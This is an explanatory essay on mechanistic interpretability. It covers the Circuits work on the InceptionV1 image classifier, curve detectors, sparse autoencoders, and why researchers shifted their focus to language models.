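# Open Questions from Vision-Model Interpretability After the Field Moved to Language Models

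## Convolutional networks and the project to reverse-engineer one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts to work out which algorithms the network has learned. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training process automatically adjusts its constants, called weights, until the outputs are right often enough, so no programmer writes down the procedure that the finished weights carry out. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, in which every instruction is readable but the variable names are gone.

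The first large project of this kind studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2018 Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, began to trace how its neurons compute what they do. Olah's group and outside collaborators published their findings in 2020 and 2021 as the "Circuits thread" in Distill, an online journal. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the thread "the original project of mechanistic interpretability". Most of the group then turned to language models, leaving an explicit list of questions about vision models that they could not yet answer. Understanding the list requires knowing what such a model computes.

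### What a convolutional network computes

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. All the numbers for one colour form a channel. A convolutional layer takes in a grid with one or more channels and outputs a new grid with new channels. A convolutional network is mostly a stack of these layers.

*Lecture 5* of a Stanford course on computer vision (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example. The image has 32 × 32 pixels and 3 channels, and a filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the 75 products and a constant called the bias to get a single number. Sliding the same filter to every position where it fits gives 28 × 28 numbers, which form one new channel. Six filters give six channels, so the filters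 in the next layer need a depth of six. In each later layer, the filter depth likewise matches the number of channels from the layer before.

After each sum, the network applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a step like this, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one big weighted sum, and extra layers would add no power.

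A toy example shows what two layers can do together. A 3 × 3 filter for a greyscale image might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch that is dark (0) except for a bright (1) right column, the sum is 3. On the mirror image, the sum is −3, which the ReLU changes to 0. On an evenly grey patch, the sum is 0. This channel therefore responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right. A second filter with every sign reversed responds to the opposite edges. If a channel in the next layer adds the two outputs, it gives 3 for either kind of edge and 0 for the flat patch, so it detects vertical edges regardless of which side is bright.

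The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges of one orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that the Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, and that units in the second layer add the members of a pair together.

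### The layers of InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed the network at Google for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Programs in the competition had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, and the network set a new state of the art. The team entered it as GoogLeNet, and the literature uses both that name and InceptionV1.

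The first three convolutions are ordinary, and interpretability researchers label them conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "Inception modules" follow, from mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs four branches in parallel on the same input: one with 1 × 1 filters, one with 3 × 3 filters, one with 5 × 5 filters, and one that takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood before a further 1 × 1 convolution. The module then stacks the output channels of all four branches. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, 480 in total.

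Large filters over many channels require a lot of computation, so the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 branches first reduce the number of input channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, called a "bottleneck". In mixed3b, only 32 channels feed the 5 × 5 filters. The Circuits researchers usually multiplied the two sets of weights together and treated the product as one connection, ignoring the ReLU in between.

At several points a pooling step also halves the width and height of the grid. Later layers represent position more coarsely and have more channels.

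| Layer | Grid | Channels | Typical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | edges regardless of which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | object boundaries, fuller curves, spirals, parting fur |
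| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512 to 832 | dog heads, cars and other objects or parts |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832 and 1,024 | last channels before the 1,000 class scores |

The group used "early vision" to mean the first five of these layers, which have 1,056 channels in total. They started there because these layers are close to the pixels, the chains of computation are short and there are few units.

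According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, an architecture first developed for text, have since taken over. InceptionV1 was already six years old when the thread began.

### Neurons, features and circuits

In this literature, a neuron is a whole channel. The layer conv2d0 applies each of its filters at 12,544 positions, and all the applications of one filter count as one neuron because they share the same weights. A neuron's activation is its output for a given input at a given position. The layer mixed3b has 480 neurons, so its activations at each position form a vector of 480 numbers.

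A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, for instance 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the rest. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a computation.

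The assumption about directions was one of three claims that opened the thread in March 2020. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) modelled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They called their own claims speculative but thought a strong version was worth stating even though it might also turn out to be badly wrong.

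Olah and colleagues first claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. Many researchers doubted this, arguing that image classifiers rely mostly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to see, and that apparently meaningful neurons were often misread. Olah and colleagues responded with evidence from thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons. One of their better examples is high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons that nobody had expected. These respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background.

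"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" also acknowledged a large exception, neurons that respond to several unrelated things. For example, neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in the layer mixed4e) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper called such neurons polysemantic and suggested that they may come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

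The second claim was that features connect through weights to form circuits, which people can also understand. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for relative position, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. Voss and colleagues explain that fixing the two channels leaves a two-dimensional grid of numbers that can be viewed as an image. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, this grid is 5 × 5, with positive weights along the shape of a curve and zero or slightly negative weights around them. Between detectors of opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron therefore responds strongly when small curves line up to form a bigger one, and small curves facing the opposite way reduce its response.

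A second circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons at the end of the circuit respond to either pathway, so they detect a dog head facing either way. The researchers had not expected training to find this solution. A cruder one would have been to respond to any jumble of snout, fur and eyes.

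In both cases they described the largest weights. The curve detectors also have a long tail of small connections, and Olah and colleagues said they did not know what many of those do. They left open whether a circuit is still a fair summary once the small connections are added up, which matters a good deal for any plan to understand a whole network.

The third claim, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The researchers called their evidence for this anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several architectures, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but had not yet shown that the same circuits, weight for weight, produce them. They did not think the whole approach would fail if universality were false, but the purpose of the work would change, because a catalogue of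 features is far more useful if it also applies to later models.

### Small claims that can fail

*Zoom In* also proposed a standard of evidence. In 2020, interpretability researchers had no agreed way to judge results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, both of which measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether a statement about a network is true. They suggested studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making empirical claims that experiments can refute.

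It is harder to make precise, testable claims about the behaviour of an entire network than about a small circuit. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In an example Olah gave later, the group removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, and the network misclassified animals that faced right.

This rigour limits scope, because a true statement about eight neurons is little help in predicting what the classifier will do with a new photograph. The essay expressed the hope that, with enough effort, statements about behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits, but it did not demonstrate this. Several of the open questions concern whether that hope is sound.

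### Where the work stood in June 2020

Three months after the essay, Olah summarized the group's progress in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk for a tutorial on 15 June 2020 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. He reported that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision.

Eighty per cent of the 1,056 early neurons is roughly 845. If coverage and understanding mean the same thing here, some 2,150 of the understood neurons are in later layers, or about one in four of the nearly 9,000 neurons there. The total of 10,000 is a round number and presumably includes other units, such as the bottleneck channels, because the layers from conv2d0 to mixed5b have only 5,808 output channels in the table that Szegedy and colleagues published. The group also judged for itself which neurons it understood.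 A few early neurons were the subject of whole articles, but many others received only a few minutes of attention, according to the overview by Olah and colleagues.

The community was also small. Olah counted more than 300 members in the project's chat channel, about 20 of them active, and about 10 researchers working on circuits projects. The talk ended with a list of questions and a challenge to fully understand just one network, because "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network". The table lists the challenge and the questions, along with the evidence the group had at the time.

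| Topic | What Olah asked | What the group had in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features | When and why do neurons come to track something a person can name? | Image classifiers seemed to have many; some networks that play Atari games seemed to have few |
| Polysemantic neurons | How common are they, why do they form, and do hidden features lie spread across many neurons? | Clear examples, but detection depended on human inspection |
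| Universality | Do the same features and circuits form across models? Is there a "periodic table" of them? | A couple of early families seen in several architectures |
| Architecture and training | How do design, sparsity and training on adversarial images shape features, and how do features develop during training? | Stray observations, such as an unusually messy first layer in InceptionV1 |
| Circuit motifs | Do abstract patterns recur from circuit to circuit? | A few candidates, such as the pooling of left-facing and right-facing cases |
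| Larger structure | How do features and circuits organise on a bigger scale? | Hand-made groupings of early neurons into families |
| Scaling | How can the method reach very large models, or very many? | Two proposals: group circuits into hierarchies, or study only the differences between networks |
| One whole network | What would it take to understand all of InceptionV1, and how would one define that? | About 3,000 neurons out of 10,000 |

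The thread grew to nine articles. Distill had introduced it as a living document, and the thread's page still reads "Expect more articles on this topic", although the journal has since stopped publishing.

### The sparse autoencoder

Much of the later work on these questions relies on the sparse autoencoder, a tool the group did not have in 2020. Their method examined a network one neuron at a time, and it didn't work well when a neuron had several meanings or a feature had no neuron of its own. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers instead look for directions in the network's activation space, by training a small second network on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method to analyze a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and Gorton brought it back to InceptionV1.

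Let x be the vector of activations in one layer, at one position of the image. The autoencoder rewrites it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here each dᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction present in x, and b is a constant offset. The amounts come from a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU, so they are never negative. The dictionary holds more directions than the layer has neurons. Gorton used two to eight times as many, and Bricken and colleagues used up to 256 times as many.

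With so many directions to choose from, an exact fit proves nothing, because countless different combinations would fit equally well. Training therefore minimises a sum of two terms,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the rewritten version of x. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every unit of every direction in use, at a price λ that the researcher sets.

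Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations x = (3, 4), the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. One description of the activations uses 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, and these amounts add up to 7. Another uses 5 of the third direction alone, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both have zero error, but with λ at 0.1 their penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second has the lower loss. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for, say, a curve at an angle that neither neuron represents by itself, the autoencoder has found a feature that inspecting the two neurons would have missed.

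The penalty also distorts the result. In the same example, the total loss is lowest when the third amount is 4.95, not 5, because the slight error adds less to the loss than the reduced penalty removes. With λ at 10, the loss is lowest when every amount is zero, which gives no information about x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, places the best interpretability between too little sparsity, which mixes features together, and too much, which discards information. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest amounts, a method that *Position* (2025) traces to 2014. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier and Vakalopoulou (2026) found that combining this hard limit with a suitable penalty works better than the limit alone. They describe sparse autoencoders as a leading tool for interpreting large vision models.

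None of this guarantees that the directions mean anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder had worked, but found none satisfactory. They also took no position on whether a network is really made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. Without a satisfactory metric, people still do most of the judging. Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation for each feature, from weak to strong, because a feature can look coherent in its top few images even when it isn't.

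## Why researchers moved from vision models to language models

The move took about a year and began when Chris Olah left OpenAI. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Olah was one of them. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview, the host says Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team "until last December". The new project was Anthropic, which trains large AI models and studies their safety. It had 17 employees at the time of the interview.

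The vision articles kept coming for a few months. The last two, *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) and *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021), appeared on 5 and 8 April, thirteen months after the thread's first article. The thread's page at Distill still describes a series of three articles on curve detectors but lists only two.

On 2 July, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, although published threads could continue. The editors said they might extend the hiatus indefinitely. On 22 December, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), all at Anthropic, published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They presented it as a first step towards doing for language models what the Circuits thread had attempted for InceptionV1.

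Distill credits nine people in its citation for the Circuits thread, and the transformer paper has 25 authors, but only Olah is on both lists. Shan Carter, another of the nine, seems to have joined Anthropic by April 2024, when Carter co-wrote a notice about job openings in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The lists don't show what the others worked on after 2021, but the research programme clearly passed to a largely new team. An account of the move therefore has to explain both why Olah changed subject and why so many people who had never worked on vision then took up the new one.

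### The case for studying the largest models

Olah gave a motive for the move in the 80,000 Hours interview. He argued that companies will keep building larger models whatever any one group does, and that large models differ in kind from small ones. For example, the largest language models of the time sometimes gave a wrong answer even though they had demonstrably learned the right one. Researchers could not observe that fault in a model that struggled to produce coherent text. If the most valuable safety research depends on large models, researchers who wait for others to provide them will always be late.

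Olah put the delay at one to three years. A safety team at a company that trains large models might lose six months or a year if it worked apart from the people training them. Academic laboratories would lose more, since many had only a couple of the specialised chips that training requires. Anthropic responded by training large models itself and putting the safety researchers in the same team.

Amodei similarly writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company from the start and "crucially, focused it on LLM's" (large language models). Elhage and colleagues opened their paper with the worry that users and developers were still discovering capabilities, some harmful, in large models years after training.

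This is good evidence of motive because it comes from the people who made the decision, and Olah stated it within months of the decision. He was also recruiting for Anthropic in the same interview, so he may have made the strategy sound tidier than it was, though that isn't a reason to think he was insincere.

This argument supports working on large models, but not language models in particular. One of Olah's examples of research that required a state-of-the-art model was a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. The study, published in March 2021, found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to the colour yellow, to the word "yellow" and to the words "lemon" and "banana". This discovery about vision came only weeks before the Circuits thread ended.

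Scale tipped the argument towards language, because anyone worried about the biggest models in 2021 was worried about language models. Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, 3.5 million times as many.

Some readers of safety research already wanted interpretability work to focus on language models. *Transformer Circuits*, an Alignment Forum post welcoming the paper, was written by someone who had urged that focus before and was "really happy to see it happening in language models."

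Yet Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96, and removed about half of the usual machinery from each layer. They hoped that patterns in tiny models would recur in large ones, and in one important case they did. In a February 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, the paper's second author, reported that the group had found a mechanism from the two-layer models in every transformer it had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. The safety argument therefore explains the choice of transformers better than it explains the small size of the first models.

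### The loss of a leader and a journal

Olah's departure from OpenAI was bound to slow the vision work, because the group was small and *Branch Specialization* grew out of an article that Olah had drafted. But the departure alone doesn't explain the move to language models. InceptionV1 was public and small, so Olah could have kept studying it at Anthropic.

The closure of Distill is an even weaker explanation, because the editors gave reasons for it that had nothing to do with vision. They were volunteers, and on some early articles they had each spent 50 hours or more improving diagrams and prose. They found it hard to mentor authors whom they might later have to reject. Critics also complained when editors published in their own journal. And the editors no longer believed that institutions would take interactive articles more seriously if a journal published them, which was the idea Distill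 was founded on.

Olah and Nick Cammarata, who both worked on the Circuits thread, helped draft the announcement of Distill's closure, so the decision was not imposed on the Circuits researchers from outside. The announcement recommended that authors publish on their own websites, and Distill's article template remained free to use, so anyone with a new finding about InceptionV1 could have published it that way. Anthropic's team published on its own website and adopted the thread's practice of printing outside comments alongside articles.

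The closure probably made the vision questions harder for outsiders to take up. When the 80,000 Hours host asked how newcomers could meet people in the field, Olah called the approach "a pretty niche thing" and pointed them to the community around Distill and its chat channel. People who asked there could get small projects from the thread. A short paper on a single family of neurons, a topic described on the thread's page as small and unusual for machine learning, could also appear in the thread, but there was no obvious place to publish one after July 2021.

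### What the transformer offered

Transformers turned out to have a property that convolutional networks lack, and it made part of their computation much easier to take apart.

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Some layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's. The others are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are ordinary layers of neurons. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs, so that only attention heads added to the residual stream.

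In a model with one layer of attention heads, the scores for the next token are then

s = D t + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ Mₕ tⱼ

t is the current token, tⱼ is the token at position j, and aₕⱼ is the share of its attention that head h gives to position j. Researchers can compute the tables D and Mₕ by multiplying the model's weights together. D lists how much each current token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token, regardless of the tokens before it. For example, D can capture that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each Mₕ lists the same kind of effect for an earlier token that head h attends to.

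Because the expression is a sum, every path through the model has a definite share in the result. If D adds 2 to a word's score, one head adds 1 and another subtracts 0.5, the score is 2.5 and nothing is left over. InceptionV1 does not divide up so neatly, because a ReLU follows each sum. If one input contributes 3 and another −4, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs 0, and there is no natural way to split that zero between the two. (The attention shares in a transformer also come from a non-linear step, so the researchers had to analyse them separately.)

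In models with two layers of attention heads, the group found a small algorithm that they named the induction head. Given the sequence A B A B A, it predicts B. A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in the second layer, working at the final A, finds a B marked "preceded by A" and raises the score of B. The algorithm needs two layers because the first head has to write the marks before the second can read them.

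Olah had already told 80,000 Hours that the team had reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits in language models and that it "actually seems quite easy". Easy results were a good reason to keep studying language models, but they can't be why the founders chose the subject, because Amodei says they chose it when they founded the company and the mathematics came later.

The success was also partial. A new method worked for attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1, but the neuron-by-neuron method of the Circuits thread did not carry over well. Elhage and colleagues reported "much less success" with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work. These layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer and are the part that most resembles InceptionV1.

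A group that had stayed with images would soon have encountered attention heads anyway, because transformers were about to displace convolutional networks in computer vision too. In that respect, the change of architecture mattered as much as the change from images to text.

### Whether the vision work was stuck

A less flattering explanation is that polysemantic neurons had stalled the vision project, and that its leader went to look for an easier area to study.

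Petrov and colleagues ended *Weight Banding* by calling the small scale of circuits one of the approach's major limitations. They also doubted whether anyone had yet used an understanding of a network's insides to design a much better one. In the interview, Olah's biggest worry about the whole programme was whether it could scale to large models. Olah also worried about polysemantic neurons, saying, "I think we just don't know why it happens", and wondered whether the problem might disappear in very large models. Anyone who thought that possible would have had another reason to study them.

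But in the same conversation, Olah said that a researcher could go "in a million directions" and find something new in each. Olah was an enthusiast, but the last two articles in the thread support the claim. Both reported patterns that span a whole branch or layer, and the group had only recently begun to study patterns that large.

The later history is stronger evidence against the idea that the move was an escape. According to Amodei, after the move the team quickly found some basic mechanisms in language models and a few interpretable neurons, but then discovered that the vast majority of neurons were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Amodei attributes this to superposition and writes that it "blocked progress for a while". In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that transformers show "a lot more" superposition than vision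 models do, and that the usefulness of the whole approach would probably depend on solving it. Olah also wrote, in a February 2023 addition to the transformer paper, that the team was relieved when other researchers found that typical neurons in language models were polysemantic, because it meant they were not the only ones to see this.

Neither Olah nor Amodei gives getting away from polysemantic neurons as a reason for the move, and the reason they do give is enough to explain the decision. The group may still have hoped to get away from them, since nobody could have known in 2020 how much worse the problem would be in language models.

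Anthropic's researchers did once abandon an image task because they were stuck. A note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread describes their attempt to understand very small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With even one hidden layer, the networks' neurons looked inscrutable, and the team "eventually switched to just directly attacking language models". The note probably dates from well after 2021, since it lists a one-layer transformer among the field's successes. The researchers contrasted their failure on MNIST with the more encouraging earlier progress on InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in the Circuits thread.

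### How language became the default for newcomers

In 2021, the better tools were for vision models, although better tools are often cited as a reason for the move to language models. OpenAI had a public website, Microscope, for browsing the neurons of image models, and Voss and colleagues say an early version of it made it possible to discover branch specialization. Anthropic had to build its own software for transformers.

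The imbalance reversed over the next few years. Nanda left Anthropic, produced teaching resources as an independent researcher, and then joined a DeepMind team that works on interpreting language models. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which Nanda wrote for newcomers, concentrates on transformer language models. By 2024 the research group EleutherAI was releasing ready-made sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. These resources came too late to have caused the original move, but they help explain why people who joined the field afterwards started with text.

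*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) is a history of who studied the insides of language models, written from the perspective of academic language research. Academic language researchers had been doing this work since at least 2016. Their dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the main computational linguistics conference added a track for such work in 2020. A separate community then grew up around Anthropic's papers. Many of its members came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They were often drawn by the argument that language models might endanger humanity and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops.

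Few of these newcomers switched from vision to language, because most had never worked on vision. They also did not know the older language research well, and researchers in that area complained that the new papers kept rediscovering known methods.

Money helped the new community grow. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They also describe MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, as a main way into the field since 2021. They do not divide the grants by year or type of model, so the total explains why there were more researchers but not why they chose text. Funding is more closely linked to that choice at Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an investor concerned with AI safety, led the company's first funding round, and Olah put its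 spending on computing at tens of millions of dollars a year. A company with that budget for large models was unlikely to keep its interpretability team on a 2014 image classifier.

A count of interpretability papers by the kind of model they examine would be the best measure of the shift, but a list in *Mechanistic?* gives a rough impression. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven works from 2024 that followed up Anthropic's use of sparse autoencoders, and only one, Gorton's, is about an image classifier. That is a wide margin, although the list isn't a random sample because Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote for readers interested in language.

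### A name that began in vision

The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates from the field's early work on vision models. Olah coined it and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were then the dominant way of explaining image classifiers. A typical saliency map shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would alter the score for a class such as "dog", but not how the network computes that score from the pixels. By 2020, several studies had also cast doubt on the maps' reliability.

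The contrast with saliency methods stopped being useful once the work moved to language models, because researchers there had never relied mainly on saliency. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal steps between a network's input and its output. A looser technical meaning covers any examination of a model's internals. The other two are any work produced by the community around Anthropic and the alignment forums, and interpretability research in general.

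The social meanings of "mechanistic" can override the technical ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which means copying internal activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda classed this technique as mechanistic, but not the paper credited there with introducing it. Meanwhile, mechanistic researchers have returned to gradient-based methods, the family that includes saliency maps.

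By 2026, the field's connection to vision models had become hard to see. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats understanding transformers as essential to mechanistic interpretability, though in 2020 a reader could have learned the whole subject without encountering them.

### The researchers who stayed with images

Academic computer vision researchers did not move to language models, and they far outnumbered the group that did. In 2020, by Saphra's count, more than three times as many papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, referred to the computer vision conference CVPR as to any of the main language conferences. The count covers machine learning in general, not interpretability, but it indicates how many people were working on images when Olah left.

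Most vision researchers interested in explanation had never adopted the Circuits approach. They had saliency maps and a growing literature on when to distrust them. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe circuit analysis as new to the field when Olah's group introduced it, and its founders left vision research before it became a standard method.

Anthropic's reasons for moving to language models also applied less strongly to university researchers. A laboratory with a couple of chips could not train a model comparable to GPT-3, but it could examine an entire image classifier. After safety research came to focus on text, people who used image models still needed answers to questions such as why a classifier had misread a photograph.

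Interpretability research on vision models has since drawn on work on language models. Gorton and others have applied sparse autoencoders to vision models, and Anthropic had adopted that method because the neurons in its language models were so hard to interpret.

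## Curve detectors: gaps in a well-studied family of neurons

When Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 in 2024, the main test case was the curve detectors, the part of the network that researchers already knew best. These are ten neurons in the layer mixed3b that respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation. The Circuits group had chosen them for close study because people disagreed about whether neurons track anything a person can name, and curves are only a small step up from the edges that most researchers agreed a first layer detects. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and mixed3b is shallow enough that the group could follow every connection back to the pixels. The group expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

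### How the ten neurons respond

The resulting study, published in 2020, made four claims. The neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany curves. They respond to curves of any colour, texture or brightness, and over a wide range of sizes. They have no second, unrelated meaning. Together, they cover every orientation.

Much of the evidence came from a single neuron, 3b:379. Its pre-ReLU value averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases across ImageNet. The group sorted images by their pre-ReLU value. Curves at the neuron's preferred orientation produced the highest values, and curves that were too flat, tilted or broken produced weakly positive ones. Images with values near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs at all, along with some curves about 45° from the preferred orientation. Curves rotated more than 45° produced the most negative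 values.

Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly were clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Researchers could check this because the neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the outputs of mixed3a. They multiplied each output by its weight to get its contribution, and found that the contributions came from the curves in the images.

Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand as "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" or "opposing curve", without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The labels matched the activations well, but the sample included equal numbers of images from each band of activation, so it greatly over-represented strong responses. In the full dataset, strong responses are so rare that most images with curves seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

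The group argued that a better measure is how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 in 89 cases out of 100, 1 in ten cases and 30 in one case. That one case is 1% of the cases but supplies 30 of the 40 units of output, or 75%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activation of 3b:379.

That leaves 45% for images where Cammarata saw no suitable curve. The group attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. The first explanation has some support, because many of the images labelled "unrelated" turned out to contain faint curves when the group displayed the contributions, and Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at so many curves. But only one person did the labelling, and the study gives no corrected figure, so it is unclear how much of the 45% labelling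 errors explain.

Drawn curves gave cleaner evidence. The group varied their orientation and curvature and found responses up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations. The group also drew sharp angles, which share some orientations with a curve. The neurons responded when one arm of the angle lined up with the curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. This is good evidence that they detect curves and not just any shape with the right orientation.

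To compare the ten neurons, the group rotated images that activated one of them and recorded how all ten responded. Each neuron's response forms a bell shape when plotted against the angle of rotation, and as one neuron's response falls, the next one's rises. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes this as a kind of equivariance, meaning that rotating the image has the same effect as switching the neurons around.

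### Gaps, double curves and echoes

The claim that the neurons cover every orientation is not fully supported. The group plotted the responses around a circle, with angle showing the curve's orientation and distance from the centre showing response strength. The ten neurons' responses look like petals, with two large gaps between them at the top and smaller gaps at the bottom.

The group's partial explanation was that mixed3b also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps. But a double curve detector's output alone doesn't show which of the two curves is present, so later neurons need input from other neurons to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues noted that other families of rotated neurons also have "holes".

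Curve detectors appear in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. The study found that in conv2d2 and mixed3a they also respond weakly to curves facing 180° from their main orientation. The group called these responses echoes. They are gone in mixed3b, and the study did not explain why they arise. By mixed4a, some curve detectors are better described as object detectors. Neuron 4a:406, for example, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

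In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went on to build by hand artificial curve neurons that respond much like the natural ones. A planned comparison of curve detectors across models never appeared. So the vision work ended with a good account of how a curve detector works but no explanation of why the family has ten members with gaps between them.

### Curve features without a neuron of their own

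Superposition offers one explanation for the gaps, because the network may represent a curve at a missing orientation with a combination of neurons.

Gorton tested this with sparse autoencoders trained on each of the five early layers. Gorton sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet image, favouring positions with strong activity, and trained on five billion activations in total. In mixed3b, the autoencoder was trained only on the 96 neurons in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. Its dictionary had eight times as many directions as inputs, which would be 768 directions.

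Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves, recording the autoencoder's features. Some features closely matched known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding at orientations where there was no neuron.

The autoencoder also split neurons that had seemed to have several meanings:

| Neuron | Earlier description | Main features Gorton found |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3b/n/359 | double curve detector | two single curve detectors and one double curve detector |
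| conv2d1/n/44 | no category | brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast, complex Gabor filters |
| mixed3b/n/376 | boundaries, especially with fur on one side | a general boundary detector and one specific to fur |

The double curve detector is the most informative case because the split was incomplete. Gorton suspected that the leftover double curve feature was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double curve feature's maximum activation fell and the two single curve features' maximum activations rose.

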